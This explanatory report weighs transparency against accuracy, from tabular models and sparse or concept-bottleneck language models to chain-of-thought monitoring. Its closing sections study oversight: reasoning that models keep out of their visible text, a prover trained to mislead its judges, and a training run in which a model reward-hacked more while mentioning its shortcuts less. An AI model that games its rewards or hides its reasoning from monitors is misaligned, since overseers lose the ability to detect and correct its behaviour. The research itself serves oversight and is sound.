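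Dimitriadis and colleagues then tested how well the two methods performed on unfamiliar data. For each dataset, they used a search algorithm to look for a region that a simpler model predicted poorly when trained only on the cases outside it. They trained both methods outside this region and tested them inside it. In the 22 datasets they kept for the comparison, both methods got worse, but the additive model's score fell by less in 18. Its average advantage was 0.25, but two datasets accounted for more than half of that, and the median was 0.12.

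That result leaves out datasets on which both methods scored below zero. On two of those, the additive model scored −111 and −232, while LightGBM scored about −5.5 on each. The additive model usually did better on unfamiliar data, but its worst failures were far worse than LightGBM's. Smooth curves can help a model extrapolate, but they can also lead to very large errors.

### Tabular foundation models

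Boosted trees were the natural black box to compare with for most of the past decade. The earlier statement by Seet and colleagues that boosted trees generally outperform neural networks on tabular data is out of date for the leading benchmarks, where *tabular foundation models* now perform best. Developers train these neural networks in advance, often on huge numbers of artificial tables. Given a new table with known outcomes, such a network can predict the missing outcomes in other rows without further training.

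Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a tabular foundation model with 220 million parameters. Prior Labs tested it on the TabArena benchmark, whose maintainers chose 51 datasets from 1,053 candidates; the chosen datasets have between 748 and 150,000 rows (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). TabArena gives each method an Elo rating, as in chess, based on how often it beats the others (*Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models*, 2026). TabPFN-3.5 scored 1,866 and a tuned combination of LightGBM models scored 1,404. By the usual Elo formula, that 462-point lead means TabPFN-3.5 would beat the LightGBM combination about 93 percent of the time.

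A method can win often but by small margins. Prior Labs also calculated how much a user of each method would gain, on average, by switching to the best method for each dataset. The gain was 16.4 percent for LightGBM and 7.0 percent for TabPFN-3.5, so LightGBM's errors were very roughly a tenth larger than TabPFN-3.5's.

Prior Labs' table for the full benchmark contains no small tree or additive model, so it doesn't show how much less accurate a transparent model would be. We can guess from the results of Dimitriadis and colleagues. If a good additive model is about as accurate as LightGBM, choosing it over TabPFN-3.5 would also increase the error by about a tenth. The two sets of results come from different benchmarks, so the true figure could be quite different.

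These results count against the claim in Rudin's 2025 paper that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems and could not do so. Some TabArena datasets may have little noise, but TabPFN-3.5's lead is broad. Training in advance may also weaken the argument that noise lets simple models match complex ones. Developers turn to simple models when they have too little data to train complex ones reliably, but a foundation model has already learned what tables usually look like, so it may avoid fitting chance patterns without being simple.

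The lead is less reliable when the test data differ from the training data. *Beyond IID* (2026), some of whose authors work on TabPFN or maintain TabArena, found that even the best foundation models of the time fell behind well-tuned conventional ones in several harder settings, such as predicting for a hospital that was not in the training data or for a later period. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5 narrowed these gaps, but well-tuned conventional neural networks still did best on datasets that were grouped (for example, by hospital), ordered in time or very large. Those networks are also black boxes, so this does not show that a transparent model would have done best.

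### What a small difference can be worth

Benchmarks measure how much accuracy is lost by using a transparent model, but they give little indication of how much that loss matters in practice. Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues (2025), in *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy*, estimated how much it matters for college admissions in Denmark, where 25 to 30 percent of students drop out. They used national records to predict which students would finish their degrees, based only on their earlier grades and the programme they entered. They scored each method by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen graduate above a randomly chosen dropout. Random guessing scores 50 percent.

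| Method | Can a person follow it? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Average school grade and programme | yes | up to 64.6% |
| LSTM (an older network for sequences) | no | 67.4% |
| Logistic regression | yes | 68.5% |
| Boosted trees | no | 68.5% |
| Transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) | no | 69.6% |

Boosted trees did no better than logistic regression, and the LSTM did worse. Only the transformer beat logistic regression, by 1.1 points. Part of that lead may come from the inputs, because the transformer received each student's grades as a sequence while logistic regression received summaries of them.

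Nielsen and colleagues then simulated a policy that cuts admissions by 10 percent by turning away the students each method ranks lowest. They estimated that ranking by logistic regression instead of the existing methods would raise government revenue by about $86 million a year. The transformer would produce 136 more graduates than logistic regression, worth about another $31 million. On these figures, logistic regression, the transparent model, achieves nearly three quarters of the transformer's gain.

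Even so, $31 million a year is a lot to pay for a readable formula, and it comes from a difference in accuracy that many researchers would consider negligible. The same 1.1 points would be worth almost nothing to a single college. Judging whether a difference in accuracy is small therefore requires multiplying it by the number of decisions and the value of each.

Danish admissions already give up some accuracy for reasons other than transparency. When Nielsen and colleagues gave the simpler models everything on file, including family background and the order of each student's preferences, AUC rose by up to 1.2 points, about as much as it did when they switched to the transformer. Legal and ethical limits keep some of this information out of admissions, and using students' preferences would encourage them to game the system. If fairness and resistance to gaming can justify a loss of this size,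 transparency might too, depending on what people would do with that transparency.

### Whether people understand the simple models better

None of these benchmarks tested whether people could read the models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* counts the terms in a formula or the questions in a tree, and most other comparisons assume that some types of model are readable. That assumption is doubtful for some of the best-performing models. The additive model that Dimitriadis and colleagues tested has a curve for each input and a surface for each pair of inputs, so a table with 50 columns would produce 50 curves and 1,225 surfaces. Like the ten-level digit tree, such a model is decomposable but not simulatable.

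In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell and colleagues directly tested how well people understood models in two public-policy settings. They asked people to predict a model's output, identify its most important input, and say how well they felt they understood it. According to Garouani and colleagues, the study found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and found that interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain. Bell and colleagues suggested that extra information about a model may confuse people and make them do worse.

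This finding undermines both sides of the debate. If people understand a small tree no better than a black box, choosing the black box loses no understanding, contrary to premise 1, and Rudin's case for the tree is weaker. But the tests covered only part of transparency. Someone can learn to anticipate a model's answers without knowing how it reaches them, as drivers do with cars. An expert given a week could check every term in a formula, and a short test with ordinary users would not measure that.

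### How large the cost is, and where it appears

Crook and colleagues think the trade-off is real but badly stated. They say it holds for some real-world tasks when development time is fixed, and that with more time a team may be able to improve both performance and explainability. Rudin agrees that interpretable models can take considerable effort and expertise, but argues that high-stakes decisions justify the effort. Crook and colleagues reply that a fair comparison would give the same hours to a team trying to reverse-engineer the black box. No benchmark described here makes that comparison. A benchmark with a fixed dataset also can't measure the improvements that come from reading a model and then correcting the data, as Rudin's team did when predicting manhole fires in New York.

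In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz apply a stricter test, counting something as a trade-off only if nobody can achieve both aims at once and the choice is hard, meaning that each option is better in some respects. They argue that once developers specify where and why they will use a model, one option is often clearly better. Hoadley's credit scores would be an easy choice, since the readable model was also the more accurate one. Choosing a model for the Danish admissions would be hard, because $31 million and a readable formula are both worth having.

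Choosing a transparent model reduces accuracy least when outcomes are noisy and the data are tables with meaningful columns, as in credit scoring and predicting arrests. In these areas, a good transparent model is often as accurate as boosted trees. It is probably less accurate than the best foundation models, with perhaps a tenth more error, though a direct comparison could change that estimate. People also demand transparency most often in these areas, so Rudin's argument matters a great deal in practice even if it covers a minority of current uses of machine learning.

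Simple models lose more accuracy when many inputs act together and there is less noise to hide the difference. Among the 40 datasets from Dimitriadis and colleagues, the largest loss was on kin8nm, which comes from a simulated robot arm with eight joints. LightGBM scored 0.82 and the additive model 0.61. The final position of the arm's end depends on how all the joints combine, and the additive model can capture only part of this with its curves for single joints and surfaces for pairs.

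These comparisons give no figure for images and language, because no small tree or additive model performs well enough to compare. To measure the tradeoff between transparency and performance there, researchers have to build a network that is easier to understand and see how much more computation it needs to perform as well as an ordinary one.

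## What it costs to build a transparent language model

Language should be one of the areas where transparency carries the largest penalty, because a word's meaning depends on many other words and superposition makes neurons hard to interpret. Between November 2025 and October 2026, four teams built language models meant to be easier to understand and gave some measure of the penalty. The results range from a small penalty to a thousand times more computation, partly because each team made a different part of the model transparent.

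All four models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. Each position in the list is called a channel. Attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's, and layers of neurons process each token's list separately. Both read from the channels and add their results back to them. At the end, the model converts a token's list into a score for every token that might come next.

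### Setting most of the weights to zero

In an ordinary ("dense") transformer, every neuron connects to every channel. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI gave each neuron only a few connections, to make it harder for the network to spread one concept over many neurons. They trained small models on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero. They began with all the weights and tightened the limit over the first half of training. The sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000.

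Gao and colleagues then looked for circuits, where a circuit is the small part of a network that is enough to carry out one behaviour. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a program. In one, it has to close quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it has to recall whether a variable is a set or a string, because Python adds to the two in different ways. For each task, they pruned the model as follows.

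1. Attach a switch to every node. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to a channel.
2. When a switch is off, freeze the node at its average activity over the training text, so that it carries no information about the current input.
3. Leave the model's weights alone and train only the switches, minimising the error on the task plus a penalty for each node that is still on.
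4. Keep the smallest set of nodes that reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 percent.

A circuit's size is the number of connections among the nodes that remain. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. When Gao and colleagues instead removed only the circuit and left the rest of the network running, performance on the task collapsed.

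A reader can check every step of the circuit for closing quotations, which has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the current position, where it determines which mark the model writes.

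A second circuit determines whether to end a Python list with one closing square bracket or, if the list is inside another list, two. One attention head detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the tokens so far, and another head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. But the same number of brackets gives a lower average in a longer list. Two opening brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, while two among 200 give 0.01, which is less than the 0.05 from a single bracket among 20. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would treat a long nested list as flat and close only one bracket. The full model did so, as did dense models of similar ability. They also got the model to treat a flat list as nested by putting a stray opening bracket in a comment before it.

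The bracket result is some of the best evidence that this kind of transparency is useful, because the researchers found the fault by reading the circuit and then confirmed it in models that nobody can read. But the circuit was hard to isolate. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues doubted that anyone could trace it without already knowing which task to look for. They spent about a researcher-day on each of the three circuits they examined by hand.

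Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Much of this comes from hardware, because graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and a sparse model's nonzero weights are scattered. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second in the circuits built for solid blocks, which scattered weights use poorly, but only about 60 trillion in the rest of the chip. Training also requires calculating updates for the zero weights, since any of them might become large enough to keep.

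Better software could make sparse models more efficient, but Gao and colleagues think even a purpose-built chip could not make them as efficient as dense ones, because the chip would need extra wiring to route each weight separately. They do not expect anyone to train the most capable models this way. In the forum post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the inefficiency a "terrible cost" and treats having to train a new model as a drawback that the team accepts in return for clean circuits.

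OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests getting around the problem by finding cheaper training methods or by using sparse models to explain dense ones. Gao and colleagues took a first step toward the second option by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with extra layers that translate between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. If this works for harder behaviours, a company could deploy the cheaper dense model and use the sparse one only for study.

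### How much of a sparse model people can read

A small circuit is useful only if the full model works the same way. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but found that pruning can produce circuits the full model does not use. In one test, the model had to choose between "him" and "her" after text such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged". The right pronoun matches the first name. Drori pruned the model using only examples with one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that did not match the second name. The full model was right 81 percent of the time when both names had the same gender, so it cannot have relied on that shortcut. Yet many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced a circuit that did.

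Pruning even found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsensical task, completing a sentence with "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. Drori blames the pruning method rather than sparse training. Drori also switched nodes off by setting them to zero instead of to their average, which may have made the problem worse. Still, the factor of 16 is weaker evidence of understanding than it first appears. The evidence for the bracket circuit is stronger, because Gao and colleagues tested a prediction based on it on the full model.

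Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights rather than circuits. They set one weight to zero and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed most. A language model read these passages and wrote up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. A good rule had to apply to no more than half of the text and recover at least 75 percent of the lost performance, while restoring the weight everywhere else could recover at most 25 percent.

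They then tested the best rule for each weight on new text. The table gives the share of nonzero weights whose rule passed on one new sample and the share whose rule passed reliably across ten.

| Model | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

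Drori's two models make the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. Sparse training made a weight about six times as likely to have a reliable description. But even in the best model, 85 percent of the nonzero weights had no reliable description.

The true share could be higher, because the rules mostly refer to a few neighbouring tokens and would miss a weight that matters only inside an unfinished quotation. The pass rates changed by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the order of the four models stayed the same. But the test is lenient about what counts as understanding, since a rule describes when a weight matters, not what it computes.

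### Limiting how many features are active

A developer can instead keep all the connections and limit how much of the network is active at once. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active pass on a signal for each token. With so many neurons and so few active, each neuron tends to specialise. For example, one responds to verbs about planning and another to the moral at the end of a story.

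To measure this, Korznikov and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini describe a neuron from the passages that activated it most. GPT-4o-mini then used only that description to guess which of 20 other passages would activate the neuron. Its guesses were right 86.6 percent of the time for the sparse model and 60.5 percent for a dense model with the same loss; random guessing would score 50 percent. A dense model with as many neurons as the sparse one scored 66.7 percent, so most of the improvement came from limiting activity rather than adding neurons.

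The circuits were small too. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to give "eat" 95 percent of the probability it had in the full model. Fourteen of 15 other prompts needed at most 50 neurons to reach that level, and the median was 12.

To find out what the limit costs, Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models of different widths and fitted the formula

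loss ≈ 1.696 × *M*^(−0.038) × *K*^(−0.015),

where *M* is the number of neurons per layer divided by 256 and *K* is the number allowed to be active. Cutting *K* from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3 percent, and making the layers 2.3 times as wide brings it back down. Compared with a model that has no limit at all, the cost is higher. The dense model with the same loss had 1,024 neurons per layer, an eighth as many. Counting the attention weights as well, each layer of the sparse model is between five and six times as large. These are tiny models of very simple text, and the formula may not hold for larger ones.

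Mack and colleagues applied a similar idea on a larger scale in the ParityTransformer, which they built at 0.2 and 1.3 billion parameters. Before each layer of neurons, the model rewrites the token's list of numbers as a sum of a few features, each a fixed direction chosen from a very large dictionary. The neurons receive only this sum, so anything the chosen features leave out cannot affect them.

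Such dictionaries normally take up too much memory. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, a conventional version raised the total to 4.5 billion parameters and trained at about a third of the speed of a dense model. Mack and colleagues avoid storing the dictionary by calculating each direction when the model uses it. Each feature has a binary ID number. For each coordinate of the direction, the chip counts the ones in a particular subset of the number's digits, then makes the coordinate positive if the count is even and negative if it is odd. The resulting directions are almost perpendicular. In the larger model, they overlap by at most about 0.04, on a scale where identical directions score 1. To save more time, the model searches the dictionary in stages, and after the first stage it considers only features linked to one already chosen.

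To reach about the same loss as a dense model, the 1.3-billion-parameter version of the transparent model needed 6.7 times as much training text and took 1.22 times as long to process each token, a combined factor of about 8. For the 0.2-billion-parameter version, the figures were 9.4 and 1.47, a combined factor of about 14. Mack and colleagues give a range of 8 to 14 for the larger model, but by this calculation the 14 belongs to the smaller one.

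This factor may not hold for a fully trained model. The larger dense model had been trained on only 3 billion tokens, or about two per parameter, and developers usually train for far longer. If the ParityTransformer falls further behind as training continues, the true cost is higher. Most of the ParityTransformer's extra cost is a longer training run, which a developer pays for only once, whereas Gao and colleagues' models are also far more expensive to use.

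Mack and colleagues compared the ParityTransformer's features with those from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that researchers train to rewrite a finished model's activity as a few features. In three well-studied tasks, changing the model's answer took fewer edits with the ParityTransformer's features. But when a language model described the features, the ParityTransformer scored 0.80 and two kinds of sparse autoencoder scored 0.86 and 0.89. The method also leaves attention as hard to follow as before. In early experiments, adding the same restriction before attention made the features less interpretable.

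Some of this transparency may be available without special training. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) found that circuits made of neurons in ordinary language models can be as sparse as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. If so, restricted models improve transparency less than researchers had assumed. But a circuit with few neurons can still be hard to read if each neuron responds to many unrelated things.

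### Routing predictions through labelled concepts

A *concept bottleneck* makes a network represent its input as named concepts before it predicts anything. A bird classifier might first estimate the colour of the wings and the shape of the beak, then predict the species from those estimates alone. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters made by Guide Labs.

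The team first built a system that labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with over 33,000 concepts, covering subjects, tone and other properties. Between the last layer of the transformer and the final scores, they then inserted a module that splits the token's list of numbers into three parts. One is a weighted sum of the labelled concepts. Another is a weighted sum of "unknown" concepts, which the model learns without labels and which are three times as numerous. The last is a remainder that neither captures. The final step is linear, so for any possible token,

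score = labelled concepts + unknown concepts + remainder.

If the model writes "goal", a user can see exactly how much of the word's score came from each concept, such as football. This final step is an additive model, but its inputs come from earlier layers that are a black box. Those layers contain about 96 percent of the parameters, and a user cannot see how they classified the text as being about football. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that people can understand the whole model, and they warn that a concept labelled "sports" might carry hidden information about gender.

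About 88 percent of the total size of the contributions came from concepts. This figure combines labelled and unknown concepts, so it does not measure how much of a prediction rests on concepts that have names. The team also tried to raise the figure to 100 percent by removing the remainder, but the model became so much less capable that they put it back.

Madsen and colleagues describe the overall performance penalty as a small offset that stays fixed as models scale. To measure it, they trained models with and without the concept module over a thousandfold range of computation, and fitted curves in which loss is proportional to computation raised to a power. For models that predict the next token, the power was −0.060 without the module and −0.070 with it. For models that fill in hidden tokens, as Steerling-8B does, it was −0.053 without the module and −0.072 with it.

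The difference between these powers is fixed, but the difference in loss changes with computation. Taken literally, the next-token figures mean that the models with concepts catch up by about 7 percent for every thousandfold increase in computation and would eventually overtake the others. This is probably an artefact, because the smallest models with concepts do unusually badly, as Madsen and colleagues acknowledge. The module accounts for about 89 percent of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only 4 percent in Steerling-8B. The experiment is fairly good evidence that the penalty did not grow over the range they tested, but it doesn't give a reliable figure for the penalty in a large model.

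Steerling-8B's results don't show how much the concepts affect performance, because Guide Labs did not train an ordinary model of the same size on the same data. Steerling-8B's loss was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 extrapolated from the small models. Its average benchmark score was within about 10 percent of the scores of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Those models also used different data and training methods, so the differences in score can't be attributed to the concepts alone.

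Guide Labs develops interpretable models, so it has a commercial interest in finding that models can be made transparent with little sacrifice. OpenAI sells dense models, so it isn't harmed by concluding that sparse ones are impractical. But OpenAI released its sparse models and code, and Drori, working in a fellowship programme run by its competitor Anthropic, reproduced the main result. Mack and colleagues work independently or at Principles of Intelligence, a research organisation. Guide Labs' scaling experiment most needs independent replication, but nobody outside the company appears to have repeated it.

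### Why the costs do not fit on one scale

| Study | What a person can inspect | What remains hard to follow | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Neurons and connections in circuits for simple tasks | Most of the network outside those circuits | 100 to 1,000 times the computation, in training and use |
| Mack and colleagues | The features that enter each layer of neurons | Attention, and what the neurons do with the features | 8 to 14 times the training computation |
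| Korznikov and colleagues | Single neurons, eight active per layer | Attention | 8 times as many neurons |
| Madsen and colleagues | Each concept's share of the final score | How earlier layers choose the concepts | No figure for computation; no growth in the penalty over the range tested |

In the table, tracing individual connections takes the most compute, and explaining only the last step seems to take the least. Deeper transparency may require more compute, but the methods also differ in how well they suit existing chips. Mack and colleagues designed theirs around the memory of a graphics processor, while Gao and colleagues prioritized clean circuits over efficiency. A better implementation could change this ranking.

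The benefits are also hard to compare. Korznikov and colleagues' 0.866 and the ParityTransformer's 0.80 are both scores for how well a language model can describe a feature, but they come from different tests on different kinds of text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did not test the ParityTransformer or Steerling-8B. For a useful comparison, researchers could train all four designs on the same text to the same loss, then ask people to predict how each model would behave on unfamiliar inputs, as Gao and colleagues did with the brackets.

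### What the results mean for premise 1

Premise 1 holds up well for language. The sparse models, the ParityTransformer and the children's-story model needed more computation or neurons to match a dense model, and Steerling-8B kept an unexplained remainder because removing it made the model less capable. None of these projects found a transparent language model that was better than an ordinary one using the same resources, whereas Hoadley did find such a model for credit scores.

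A developer with a fixed budget could not buy extra computation to make up for transparency, so its transparent model would perform worse. Madsen and colleagues' curve for ordinary next-token models gives a rough idea of how much worse. On that curve, cutting computation to an eighth raises the loss by about 13 percent, to a hundredth by about 32 percent, and to a thousandth by about 51 percent. A hospital or bank that needs only a moderately capable model might accept a 13 percent increase, but a company competing to have the most capable model probably would not.

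These figures come from early methods and do not show how efficient later ones could become. Gao and colleagues found that making a sparse model wider, without adding nonzero weights, improved both its predictions and its circuits. But they could not yet scale the method beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They also raise the possibility that more capable models do some things in ways that have no simple description. If so, no amount of computation would make those models fully transparent.

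No fully transparent language model is available yet. For transparency, developers of the most capable models rely more on reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, which requires no new architecture. OpenAI considers this immediately useful, but warns that depending on it entirely would be a brittle strategy.

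## What it costs to keep a model's written reasoning readable

Developers of the most capable language models train them to work through a problem in writing before they answer. This text, often called a chain of thought, offers a second kind of transparency, because a person or another language model acting as a monitor can read it without knowing anything about the network's weights.

A model's written reasoning can reveal something about its computation because the model partly depends on that text. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so a model with 50 layers can do only about 50 steps in sequence before it has to write something. Each written token then becomes part of the input for the next, so a calculation that needs 500 steps in a row has to carry its intermediate results in the text. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues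 (2025) recommended reading this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave, alongside other safety methods. They warned that some misbehaviour would still go unnoticed, and that developers' choices could make the text less informative.

### Why readable text may not be a faithful record

Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. A model may not need the text to solve easy problems. A model asked for 17 × 6 might compute 102 within its layers and then write "10 × 6 = 60, 7 × 6 = 42" because worked solutions in its training data look like that. The steps are correct, but the answer would have been the same without them. The text can also leave out what most influenced the answer. A model that copied an answer from a file it was not supposed to open might write a plausible derivation and never mention the file.

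In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) distinguish the *legibility* of a solution from an account of how the model reasoned. A solution is legible if a reader can check whether it is correct, however the model found it. A published proof is legible, but it usually omits the mathematician's failed attempts. A faithful record of those attempts might be impossible to follow. In Lipton's terms, a legible solution that does not reflect the model's computation is a post-hoc explanation.

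### The prover-verifier experiment

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much accuracy a model loses when its reasoning is kept legible, using grade-school maths problems with known answers. They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely, and scored each output only on whether its final answer was correct.

The model's accuracy rose during training, but its solutions became longer, and it began solving each problem in several ways. Late in training, much of the text was unintelligible even when the answer was right. People hired to judge the solutions, with 45 seconds for each, became slower and less accurate than they had been with the starting model. The decline was greatest on problems the model often got wrong, where checking is most useful.

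To keep the solutions legible, Kirchner and colleagues set up a game between two models. The larger one, the prover, writes solutions, and the verifier scores how convincing they are. In the main experiment, the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's computation. A prompt tells the prover to be either helpful, convincing the verifier with correct solutions, or sneaky, convincing it with incorrect ones. Each round starts with fresh copies of both models and goes as follows.

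1. Train the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using examples from the starting model and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. Train the prover against this verifier. A solution that scores 0.8 above the average for its problem earns 0.8 if it suits the role (correct and helpful, or incorrect and sneaky) and loses 0.8 if it does not. Any solution that is not above average gets −1.
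3. Stop when the sneaky solutions are as convincing as the correct helpful ones, and add the new solutions to the next verifier's training data.

Later verifiers therefore learned from subtler mistakes, and sneaky provers needed more and more training to fool them. Although the prover had trained only against the small verifier, the human judges also became faster and more accurate over the rounds at evaluating the helpful solutions. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's, and many more of them were correct.

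The helpful prover still achieved only part of the accuracy gain that came from training for correctness alone, though the gap narrowed in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a "legibility tax".

The method worked only with verifiers of a suitable size. A verifier as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to read, while one with a ten-thousandth of the computation made training unstable and produced a weak prover. The method also taught the prover to mislead people. In a pilot study with some design flaws, judges got worse at spotting errors in sneaky solutions from later rounds. Training requires an answer key, which developers lack for many of the tasks they most want to check.

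Kirchner and colleagues suggest avoiding the loss of accuracy by letting the model reason in any form and then write a separate proof for people to check. This might restore the accuracy, but only by giving up on readable reasoning. That may be acceptable for a maths problem, since people can check a proof without knowing how the model found it, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know why a model deleted a file.

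### Model size and length of reasoning

In *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues measured how much an observer can learn from written reasoning in a wider range of tasks. A model is *monitorable* to the extent that an observer can identify particular aspects of its behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. Some of their tests add something to the prompt that changes the model's answer, such as a hint, and check whether an observer can tell from the reasoning that the addition mattered. Others check whether the reasoning contains steps the task requires, or whether an observer can tell that the output has some property, such as a hidden flaw.

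Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Guan and colleagues also found that a developer could replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer, and the smaller model would be about as capable and easier to monitor. It takes more computation to run, because the extra tokens outweigh the saving on each one. For example, if a model a quarter of the size needed eight times as many tokens to match the larger one, it would use about twice as much computation.

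This result complicates premise 1. Letting a given model reason for longer usually improves both its performance and its monitorability, so the two do not conflict, although longer reasoning takes more computation and time. They conflict when a developer improves performance by using a larger model instead of longer reasoning.

Guan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, at the scale developers then used, did not materially reduce monitorability. They measured something different from Kirchner and colleagues, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. A solution that is too hard for a person to check in 45 seconds may still contain everything a language model needs to work out what happened. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) even treats better monitorability as a possible by-product of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

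### Why better models need the text less

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) is less encouraging. It tracks two abilities that should make a model harder to monitor: solving problems without written reasoning, and controlling what the reasoning contains, for instance by leaving out a certain word when asked. A model that cannot control its reasoning in this way on request would probably struggle to hide a plan from a monitor.

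The ability to solve problems without writing improved as perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token: a value of 8 means that it is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. It is the exponential of the loss that developers minimise in the first stage of training, so

lower loss → lower perplexity → more reasoning without text.

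This links performance directly to opacity, because the quantity that falls is the standard measure of how well a language model predicts. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collected further evidence of the same correlation and urged all leading developers to publish their figures. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its real reasoning when it has the chance. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies, but still concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

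Some changes in architecture have a similar effect. With *recurrent depth*, a model passes its numbers through the same layers several times before writing the next token. Fifty layers used ten times allow about 500 steps in sequence, so the long calculation described earlier would no longer have to pass through the text. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on AI news, relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had adopted this technique and that nobody had yet seen it cause trouble in OpenAI's model Astra. But OpenAI's documentation for Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, states that the model's reasoning contained less incriminating information about misbehaviour than that of earlier models. Recurrent depth may not be the cause, since Astra differs from its predecessors in other ways.

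The evidence on how much control models have over their written reasoning is mixed. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that larger models had somewhat more control, but that it fell quickly with further training and with longer reasoning. By November, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control, so the developer's methods seem to matter as well as the model's size. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its reasoning than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test did not yet exist.

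According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report from the British government's AI Security Institute, the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

### Google's accidental penalty

Training can also make a model's reasoning less informative without making the model more capable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that penalised shortcuts. A shortcut, or reward hack, is a way to score well without doing the task properly, such as writing code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. Google accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well.

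A model can reduce such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less. In this run, terms associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 percent more common, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

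Suppose that the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that the total grew in line with the signs in the solutions.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On these figures, unmentioned shortcuts quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only a tenth. The vocabulary declined much more, so the remaining mentions were probably shorter or vaguer. Shortcuts became more common overall, but anyone judging the run by its vocabulary would have thought they were becoming rare.

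In a comparable Google run, the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring process, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Neither run was planned as an experiment, and the penalised one was small and not part of any model Google released, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere. Dragan and Popa give the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

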